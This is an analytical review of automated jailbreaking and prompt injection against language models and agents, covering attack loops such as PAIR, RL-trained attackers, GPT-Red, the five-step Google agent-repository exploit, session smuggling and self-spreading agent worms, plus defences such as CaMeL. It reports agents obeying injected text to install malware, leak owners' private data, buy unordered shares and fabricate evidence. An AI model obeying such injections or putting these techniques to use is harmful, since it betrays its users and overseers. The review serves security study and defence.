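The kind of search that found KataGo's weakness also works on language models, with sentences in place of moves. The usual aim is a jailbreak. An attacking model writes a message, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacker uses the result to write a better message. Because the target responds to ordinary language, the attacker can use what it has learned about how people persuade one another.

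### From test questions to an attack loop

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that made a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, given a hand-written prompt. A second copy of Gopher wrote the questions. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability r that each reply was offensive.

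At first the question writer simply continued a list of questions to ask someone, and 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, with

reward = −log(1 − r)

This reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and about 4.6 when r is 0.99, so the question writer gets the most reward for replies that are almost certainly offensive. After training, its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because it kept using one topic on which the chatbot gave offensive replies. Perez and colleagues could limit this repetition by penalizing the question writer for straying from the original model's writing, but its questions then drew fewer offensive replies.

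The question-writing model did not receive the chatbot's answers as input and learned only from the reward. Its questions were not strictly jailbreaks, because nobody had trained the chatbot to refuse anything.

An attacker that can read the answers may need no special training. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced a method called PAIR, which runs in a loop:

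1. The attacker receives a harmful request as its objective and writes a prompt, along with an assessment of how the prompt improves on the last one.
2. The target answers the prompt.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.
4. If it doesn't, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go back to the attacker, which tries again.

The attacker sees the whole history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt without that history. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops in parallel for up to three rounds, so the attacker had at most 90 tries at each request. An earlier method, which used the target's gradients to find strings of characters, took about 256,000 queries per request. Across 100 requests, PAIR obtained harmful answers 88% of the time from Vicuna, an open model, 73% from Gemini Pro and 48% from GPT-4, but only 4% from Llama 2 and none from Claude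 2. These models are now long out of date.

Measured jailbreak success rates depend a good deal on which model judges the answers. On 100 sample answers, GPT-4 agreed with human experts most often but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, so their success rates are probably too low.

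### Attackers that learn from practice

Reinforcement learning changes an attacker's weights, so it can build on what worked in earlier requests, while PAIR's attacker starts over with each one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained small open models this way against GPT-4.1. The best attacker, with 14 billion weights, used several turns of conversation and succeeded on 90% to 91% of requests in two standard collections, and on 82% to 93% across three different targets. A nine-billion-weight reasoning model almost never succeeded before this training, partly because its own safety training made it refuse the task. After the training, it succeeded on 71% to 79% of requests with a single message.

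How far this skill extends to new goals is less clear. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised an eight-billion-parameter attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practised, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on unfamiliar ones. The trained attackers' successful messages were also slightly less varied than the untrained model's, a milder form of what happened with Gopher. Rewarding variety sometimes helped, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

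An attacker can also improve by rewriting its method of attack instead of individual messages. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave a coding agent a program that produces attacks. The agent edits the program, a fixed test scores the resulting attacks, and the agent uses the score and the individual failures to choose its next edit. On models that had played no part in developing the attacks, the average success rate was 17 points higher than that of the strongest existing method.

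### Four reasoning models against nine targets

These methods need extra machinery, such as a judge that steers the search, a training run or a program to edit. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) used none of this and let two models talk to each other. The attackers were reasoning models, which write out a plan, hidden from the target, before each message.

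The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers prepared 70 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. In each conversation, the attacker's system prompt contained one request and instructions to get the target to fulfil it. The conversation opened with a greeting and ran for ten turns. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see everything said so far, so the attacker could build up to the harmful request gradually. Each attacker tried every request on every target, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

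Three judge models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. A 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. Agreement among the judges was 0.883 for overall consistency but only 0.516 for giving exactly the same score, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges were hardly independent, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was a target and had helped to write the requests. The researchers therefore scored 100 replies themselves, and their averages closely matched the judges' (0.925). They could check the accuracy of only some of the harmful content, so a top score means that a reply looked usable, but its instructions may not have worked.

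In one of two controls, they sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, and the average harm score was below 0.5. Even DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most top-scoring answers, gave only three, so the conversations clearly made a difference.

For the other control, Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it writes, as the attacker, with the same instructions. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score, and they conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. One non-reasoning attacker is weak evidence for that. One of the reasoning attackers also did badly: replies to Qwen3 235B averaged 0.55, lower than the 0.885 for DeepSeek-V3 on its smaller set of requests. Reasoning probably helps, but it clearly isn't enough for a high success rate.

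### What a 97.14% success rate means

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the top harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of an attacker with a target. It does not mean that 97% of attempts worked.

Pooling results in this way can make a modest success rate look very high. Suppose that each pairing had an independent 10% chance of succeeding on a given request. The chance that at least one of the 36 would succeed is

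1 − (1 − 0.1)³⁶ ≈ 0.98

With 70 requests, one would expect about 68 successes, which is the number in the study.

Results differed widely between the actual pairings. The table shows all four attackers and seven of the nine targets. An attacker's row counts the requests on which it got a top score from at least one of the nine targets. A target's row counts the requests on which at least one of the four attackers got a top score from it.

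| Model | Role | Requests reaching the top score (of 70) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61.43% |
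| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 2.86% |

These figures imply that between 10% and about 47% of the 2,520 conversations reached the top score. The share is at least 10% because the seven targets' totals add up to 255 requests, and each of those requests took at least one successful conversation. It is at most about 47% because no attacker can have beaten a target on more requests than either model's own total.

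Counting single replies gives much lower numbers. Among the categories, replies about cybercrime received the top score most often (7.89%) and replies about drugs least often (2.31%). This count understates the danger, because an attacker needs only one good answer and may use the first few turns for small talk. The 97.14% figure is relevant to someone who can try every pairing and doesn't care which one works. A company choosing a model for its product would learn more from the targets' rows.

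### Why Qwen3 failed, and who supplied the tactics

Qwen3 235B failed mostly through its own mistakes. Against its instructions, it often announced the questions it intended to ask or explained its strategy, and the target then refused. At other times it confused its role with the target's and steered the conversation towards safe topics, as if its job were to prevent a jailbreak. Its conversations produced 2,003 refusals, compared with 801 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

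Among the successful attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which gave it the highest average harm score of the four attackers.

A clumsy or reluctant attacker can make a target look safer than it is. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a test of only 15 conversations, the attacking model refused to write three of its messages to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini seemed resistant partly because it faced fewer attacks.

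The attacking models in Hagendorff and colleagues' study were less autonomous than its title might suggest. Nobody supervised them during the conversations, but their instructions explained how to spread an attack over several turns, how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. The researchers had refined these instructions through extensive pretesting. Given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed.

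The tactics largely followed the instructions too. The attackers used flattery or rapport-building in 84.75% of cases, an educational or research setting in 68.56%, a hypothetical situation in 65.67% and heavy technical jargon in 44.42%. Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond the strategies they had supplied, so the experiment is better evidence that these models can carry out a persuasion plan than that they can invent one. The attacks still pass the authorship test, because the models wrote every message and adapted it to the target's last reply.

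### How much the capability gap matters

It is hard to tell what makes a good attacker from four that differ in many ways. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, compared more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their tendency to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. They then used four methods, including PAIR, against 29 targets on 50 harmful requests.

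They counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded, and kept the best method's result for each pair. Their success rates are therefore also pooled, but in the same way for every pair.

To measure capability, they used MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, each between 0 and 1, the capability gap is

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

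The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a line for each target, and the median line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the two models are equally capable, this means the attacker would succeed on 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 80% and the target scores 62%, the attacker would succeed on about 68% of requests. With the scores reversed, the rate would fall to about 9%.

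One possible reason is that a more capable target follows its safety guidelines more reliably and is better at working out what a user really wants. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers have some understanding of how to persuade. But more capable models tend to score higher in every subject, so the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

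The researchers also used the line to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, treating a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. The forecast success rate keeps falling as the models they attack pass that score. This is a big simplification, because people reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, and the four methods don't.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores. Llama 2 is known for also refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Thorough safety training can evidently make up for a lack of general ability, at least against these attacks.

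The rule may also not hold for specialised attackers. Panfilov and colleagues warned that it might fail if training could turn a weak model into a strong attacker, and this seems to have happened with the 14-billion-weight model that got GPT-4.1 to break its rules on about 90% of requests. GPT-4.1 was an old model by 2026, and the attacker had been trained against it. But the attack also worked on other models, which suggests that the attacker had learned more than GPT-4.1's particular weaknesses.

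A jailbreak can fail because the target model isn't capable enough to follow it. *JailMeter* (2026) rescored eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was concrete and complete and matched the original request. Attacks succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models agreed to help but couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions, so their answers were useless.

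Models of similar ability can also have very different weak points. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, and 108 of 945 attacks (11.43%) succeeded. Attacks on Opus succeeded least often (7.94%) and attacks on Gemini most often (16.83%). In a scenario about protecting a secret, however, 9 of 15 attacks on Opus succeeded, compared with 1 of 15 on each of the other models. In a scenario involving false claims of authority, 8 of 15 attacks on Gemini succeeded and none on the others did.

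Results from so few contests could be luck, so the researchers repeated both scenarios with 60 contests per target. Opus lost the secret 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times. False authority worked 26 times on Gemini, once on GPT-5.4 and never on Opus. No single measure of capability could have predicted both results. The capability gap is useful for comparing large groups of models, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular attack will work on a particular model.

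### How developers use the same method

Developers use such attackers for red teaming and train their models on what the attackers find. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such effort that any company has published. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. GPT-Red practiced prompt injection more than jailbreaks, but the training works in much the same way for both.

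GPT-Red gets much more information than PAIR's attacker does. It receives a goal, the user's latest message, and the web page, email or file it may write in. It can test drafts on the target a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes receives a record of every step the target took, and often the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text. Judge models also give it feedback.

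The attacker gets a reward only if its final attack achieves the goal and follows the rules, for example by changing only the part of a page that an outsider could control. The target gets a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. In the jailbreak exercises, the attacker's reward depends on how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the target to translate it, since the attacker would gain nothing new from the reply.

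Both sides learn at the same time, much as in the nine rounds of attack and defence with KataGo. In early experiments with one target, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against a varied group of models, as Tseng and colleagues had suggested for Go. The group included models that resisted different kinds of attack, so the attacker had to look for each model's own weaknesses.

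This produced more inventive attacks than Hagendorff and colleagues saw. GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it learned to write text that imitated the target's reasoning, and the target treated that text as its own. Nobody had published this tactic when GPT-Red found it, though another team discovered it independently at around the same time.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when limited to one untested attack. GPT-Red, which could test its drafts, succeeded in far more scenarios than the people did. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

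GPT-Red was also tested on an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts now succeed against GPT-5.6. The model also resists 95.9% of a set of attacks that imitate its reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models. Going by the experience with KataGo, a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test.

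### Whether more capable models weaken the safety of others

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude from their results that as models get better at reasoning, they also get better at breaking the safety training of other models, especially earlier and less capable ones. They call this "alignment regression". Successive generations of models could therefore make AI systems as a whole less safe, even if each new model is better behaved than the last.

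Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's average success rises steadily with its general ability. Attacks that GPT-Red found in training worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. A model that stays in use without changes will therefore probably become easier to break as attackers improve.

For safety to decline overall, though, the target models would also have to fall behind, and many have improved. *JailMeter* found lower success rates on newer models, most clearly within a single family. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak methods, reports an average success rate of about 17% for two of the more robust models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though advanced attacks over several turns still exceeded 50%. Some of GPT-5.6's resistance comes from a strong attacker, so in that case better attacks led to a safer model, contrary to what the regression claim would suggest.

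*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models and found that robustness did not rise with each generation. However, with only three runs per model, its standard statistical test could not have shown a significant difference between any two generations.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which three Anthropic models were given 7,826 harmful requests. Franco used two methods against all three models. In tree of attacks, the attacker writes many versions of a prompt, drops those that do badly and develops the rest. In the other method, the attacker rewrites the request once, using a persuasive strategy, and gets no feedback. Each method made one attempt per request, although a tree-of-attacks attempt can involve many prompts. An attempt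 counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

| Target, from oldest to newest | Tree of attacks | One persuasive rewrite | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst, mainly because it was much easier to persuade with a single message. But Franco tested it some months after the other two and used a newer attacker, which may have written more persuasive prompts. That would be the effect that Hagendorff and colleagues described. The difference could also mean that Anthropic's newer model was less robust than the one before. Franco never used both attackers on the same target, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

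The regression claim is right about attackers but too broad a claim about safety as a whole. Newer models often resist attacks better, though the improvement has not been steady, while older models face increasingly strong attackers.

Success rates also don't measure how useful a successful answer is. Jailbreaks used to make answers worse, because a target that had to work through a complicated disguise often answered less competently. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks on five models and found that it shrinks as models become more capable. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, the loss was negligible on four of five benchmarks. Jailbreaks that work on strong models may be rarer than they used to be, but they give the attacker nearly all of the model's capabilities.

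## Hostile instructions passed from agent to agent

An attacker has to talk to a model to jailbreak it, but can carry out a prompt injection just by writing something that an agent will read. That agent can then pass the text on to others.

### Why an agent takes data for instructions

A conventional program keeps its commands apart from its data. A payroll program adds up the figures in a file, and unless it has a bug, nothing in the file can make it send an email. A language model lacks this separation because it reads everything as one run of text. Developers put markers between the parts of the text, but the model has to learn to respect them, and what it learned can fail on unfamiliar wording. GPT-Red exploited this weakness by writing text that its target treated as the target's own reasoning.

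Messages from other agents add two weaknesses. The first is borrowed authority, where a message carries the permissions or standing of the agent that sent it, even if the words came from a stranger's web page. This can do harm even if the receiving agent follows its instructions perfectly, since those instructions may tell it to obey the sender. The second is unearned trust, where an agent accepts from another agent what it would question or refuse from anyone else. This trust comes from the model's own habits, so better training could reduce it.

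### Do models trust other agents more than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, to install malware on the computers they were using. The request came from a user, from text hidden in a document the model had looked up, or from a second agent that had read the document and passed the request on. Seventeen models ran the malware when a user asked, 15 when the request was in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

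These figures are shares of models, not of attempts. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. The results were similar for the most effective wording for each route, which worked on 14 of the 18 models through a document and on all 18 through another agent.

The paper concludes that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but few of its results bear on this directly. Only three models had resisted instructions from either the user or the document. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, ignored the document but obeyed the user. The third, Llama 4, was the only model that refused a user and then obeyed an agent.

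Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust. The user's message and the document surrounded the command with urgent demands and orders to disregard what the model knew, which may have made the request look suspicious. The agent in the middle dropped all this and sent only the command, to an agent whose only job was to run what it received. Isolating trust would require a user to send the same bare command to the same agent, which none of the three routes did.

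In a follow-up with three of the models, passing the request through another agent gave some protection. The agents had only a tool for testing network connections, and the attack tried to slip in an extra command with the network address. This worked when the request came from a user or a document, but it failed every time it came through another agent, because the receiving agent picked out the address and ignored the rest. When the tool was a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the attack worked again on all three models.

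Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) has clearer examples of unearned trust. The company tested an internal platform on which more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, post in a forum, exchange messages and trade. The testers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each one contacted the same target about an invented audit and named the other two as fellow auditors, so a target that tried to check the story would be asking the attackers. One target gave them the names of five agents it had been messaging and summaries of the conversations. Another added text from the attackers to its own system prompt. Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft does not report how often the attack succeeded.

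Training agents to be generally more suspicious of one another would probably make their group decisions worse. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Most of these groups already gave too little weight to the one member who knew better, which is the problem that more distrust would probably aggravate.

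### Teams that check less

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents check less when they work in teams, even when nobody is attacking them. A team may therefore not be safer than a single agent, even though its other members could notice when one of them goes wrong. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

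Programs built by teams generally caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The difference was about five points with Opus 4.1 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues then checked whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents had an advantage of 24 percentage points. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the advantage to four points, so they account for about 84% of it. This is a statistical association, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16%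 of a smaller gap, and that could be chance.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. The experiment involved no attack, but if an injected instruction caused a harmful change in one part of a program, the agents could presumably miss it for the same reasons.

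### How a public agent could start a privileged one

Google keeps the code for its Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents, in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change, called a pull request. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report from the security company Pillar Security, describes how an outsider could use one of the repository's agents to start another agent that only trusted people were supposed to control.

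The first agent sorted new pull requests and could label them or comment on them. The second had wider powers and started only when a trusted user posted a comment beginning with its name. The weak point was that the sorting agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account, which Google had given the status of collaborator. The attack works in five steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request with a note to the sorting agent in its description.
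2. The sorting agent reads the note, which presents a certain comment as a routine part of the project's review procedure.
3. The sorting agent posts the comment, which begins with the second agent's name.
4. An ordinary script checks whether the account that posted the comment is trusted. It is, so the script starts the second agent.
5. The second agent takes the rest of the comment as its user's request.

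The sorting agent ignored the first attempts, apparently because its system prompt told it to follow the project's contributor guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin wrote the note to look like part of those guidelines.

Nobody had limited which commands the second agent could run, so an attacker could use it to steal an access token, a kind of password for programs. The token did not allow changes to the code, but its holder could edit other people's comments and approve pull requests as GitHub's automation account. An attacker could therefore submit malicious code in one pull request and use a second one to make it look as if a maintainer had requested an automated review of that code and it had passed. A person would still have to accept the code.

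Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The vulnerable setup was real, but Lisichkin demonstrated the hand-off between the agents and the forged approval in a replica, using test accounts. On the live repository, another researcher had already got the sorting agent to post injected text, and the automation account had approved changes after a collaborator asked for a review. Each step of the attack was therefore plausible there, but Lisichkin does not report running the whole attack on the live system.

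Google made the repository more secure and credited the finding, but paid no reward. It replied that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code, and that it doesn't reward reports of attacks that depend on deceiving a person. Google was right that the attack could not change the code by itself, but the forged history was meant to mislead the maintainer, who was the last safeguard.

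A few days after the discovery, Google added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed new bug reports, and the other wrote fixes when a trusted user asked. Lisichkin recorded an attack in which a bug report led to the theft of the collaborator account's own long-lived token, but does not say whether the attack ran in the replica or on Google's repository. Google removed these agents. It also said that an internal review step stood between the public repository and its own codebase, which reduced the danger.

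Under the authorship test, this is a human attack, since a person wrote the instructions and the sorting agent only relayed them. Only the sorting agent's mistake depended on learned behaviour. The script that started the second agent worked as written, checking who had posted the comment but not where the text came from. A better-trained sorting agent might have resisted the note, but giving the agent a separate account without collaborator status would have stopped the attack however it behaved.

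### Session smuggling

The sorting agent passed on the hostile instructions unwittingly. A malicious agent can also adapt what it sends as it learns about its target. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated such an attack, which it calls agent session smuggling.

The attack uses a feature of Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different companies work together. When one agent asks another for help, they share a session in which both can send several messages and keep track of earlier ones. The malicious agent accepts a normal request but sends extra questions or instructions before it delivers the answer. The user normally sees only the final answer, which can still be good.

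In both demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for news about the AI market. In the first, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant sent what looked like extra steps needed for the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user never ordered.

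The attack does not rely on a flaw in the standard, so any system in which agents hold extended conversations could be vulnerable. The risk is lower if one organisation controls all the agents. Palo Alto Networks had not seen the attack outside its own tests.

It mainly recommends that a person confirm any sensitive action through a channel the model can't influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. It also suggests that the agent compare each new message with the original request and end the session if the conversation drifts. That might stop a share purchase when the user only asked for news, but malicious clarifying questions would be harder to detect because legitimate ones are a normal part of delegated work. Signed credentials would prove which agent is sending the messages, though a correctly identified agent can still be malicious.

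### Instructions that spread themselves

An injected instruction becomes a worm if it also makes the agent send copies of it to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites two prototypes from 2024. Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, targeted applications built on generative AI and needed no click from the victim. In Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, malicious prompts copied themselves across connected agents. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, more powerful models carried out Prompt Infection's attacks more effectively, as expected if the worm depends on agents following instructions well.

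*AgentWorm* (2026), first published under the name ClawWorm, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active agents. A single message is enough to infect an agent. The infected agent then changes its own configuration so that the worm survives a restart, carries out the attacker's instructions each time it starts up, and sends the worm to every new agent it encounters. The attack was run only on a controlled test system, with five models. It also worked on a second agent platform, so the weakness isn't limited to OpenClaw's code.

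Microsoft Research tried a simpler worm on its internal platform. In a message presented as a relay game, a tester asked one agent for private data about its owner's digital wallet and told it to forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls, at the expense of the agents' owners.

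Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new spreaders each infected agent creates on average:

R = contacts × chance of obeying × chance of passing it on

Suppose each agent spreading the message contacts 8 others, each of these has a 0.3 chance of obeying it, and an agent that obeys has a 0.5 chance of passing it on. Each spreader then produces an average of R = 8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2 new spreaders. Each generation is on average 20% larger than the last, and the tenth has about six spreaders for every one at the start. If training halves the chance of obeying, R falls to 0.6 and the worm dies out after an expected total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 spreaders, including the first.

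An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. In this example, each contact has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of becoming a spreader. A worm that starts with one agent dies out only if each of the 8 contacts either doesn't spread it or starts a branch that dies out. The chance s that this happens therefore satisfies

s = (0.85 + 0.15s)⁸

which gives s ≈ 0.65. About two in three attempts would fail by themselves, but an attacker can send the first message again at almost no cost.

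Microsoft's worm is a special case in which each agent forwarded the message to one other and all of them obeyed, so R was exactly 1. This fits how the message kept circulating without multiplying. The chain was also fragile, because if each agent had been 90% likely to comply, the message would have had only a 53% chance of getting through all six.

The formula also treats agents as independent, which they often aren't. If 30% of the agents in a network run on a model that always obeys and the rest on models that never do, the average chance of obeying is 0.3. But an infected agent surrounded by others on the vulnerable model would infect all of them. An organisation that uses one model for everything could therefore have a much higher R than one calculated from the average.

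Any of the three factors can bring R below 1. In the example, cutting contacts from 8 to 6 lowers it to 0.9 without changing the model. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how far and how fast messages can travel and quarantining suspected worms. It also saw agents become harder to fool without any change by the developers. The tests prompted discussion on the forum, and one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post. Other agents later repeated its language while refusing attacks that had worked before. The same channels can also carry falsehoods. In another test, a tester prompted one agent to post a false accusation, which drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.

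An agent can also change an attack while passing it on. In one of Microsoft's tests, an agent received a short message with instructions to act as another agent's "onboarding buddy" and ask about its set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which is why this case passes the authorship test. Over five messages, the target disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The questions contained no trace of the original attacker, so the target had little chance of finding out who wanted the information.

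### Separating control from data

Most defences against prompt injection train the model to ignore instructions in documents, filter those instructions out or mark the untrusted text. All of these still depend on learned behaviour. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead restores some of the separation between commands and data that ordinary software has. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary of some meeting notes to a colleague:

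1. A privileged model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy.

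An instruction hidden in the notes could distort the summary, but it could not add a second email, because the program already fixes the steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection.

This protection can fail when agents work together, even if every agent uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database. The instruction did not affect the plans of the database agent or the coordinator, but the coordinator's message to the messaging agent included the summary with the instruction still in it. The messaging agent's privileged model treated that message as its user's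 request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, which is another case of borrowed authority. They also prove that it is a general problem for teams of agents that call one another as tools, provided that users can ask for any ordinary combination of steps. Suppose an agent reads untrusted data. If there is an agent below it, a user can ask it to read the data and then instruct the lower agent based on what it read. If there is only an agent above it, the upper agent can ask it to read the data and then send it a second instruction based on the answer. In both cases, an agent receives untrusted text in what it treats as its user's request.

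The Multi-CaMeL defense splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instruction, such as "send the attached text to the named recipient." The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so data derived from that output must be passed as values.

To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents. For each model and set-up, the table gives the attack success rate across 949 tasks under attack and the share of 97 tasks completed when there was no attack.

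| Model | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks: Multi-CaMeL | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks: Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
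| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

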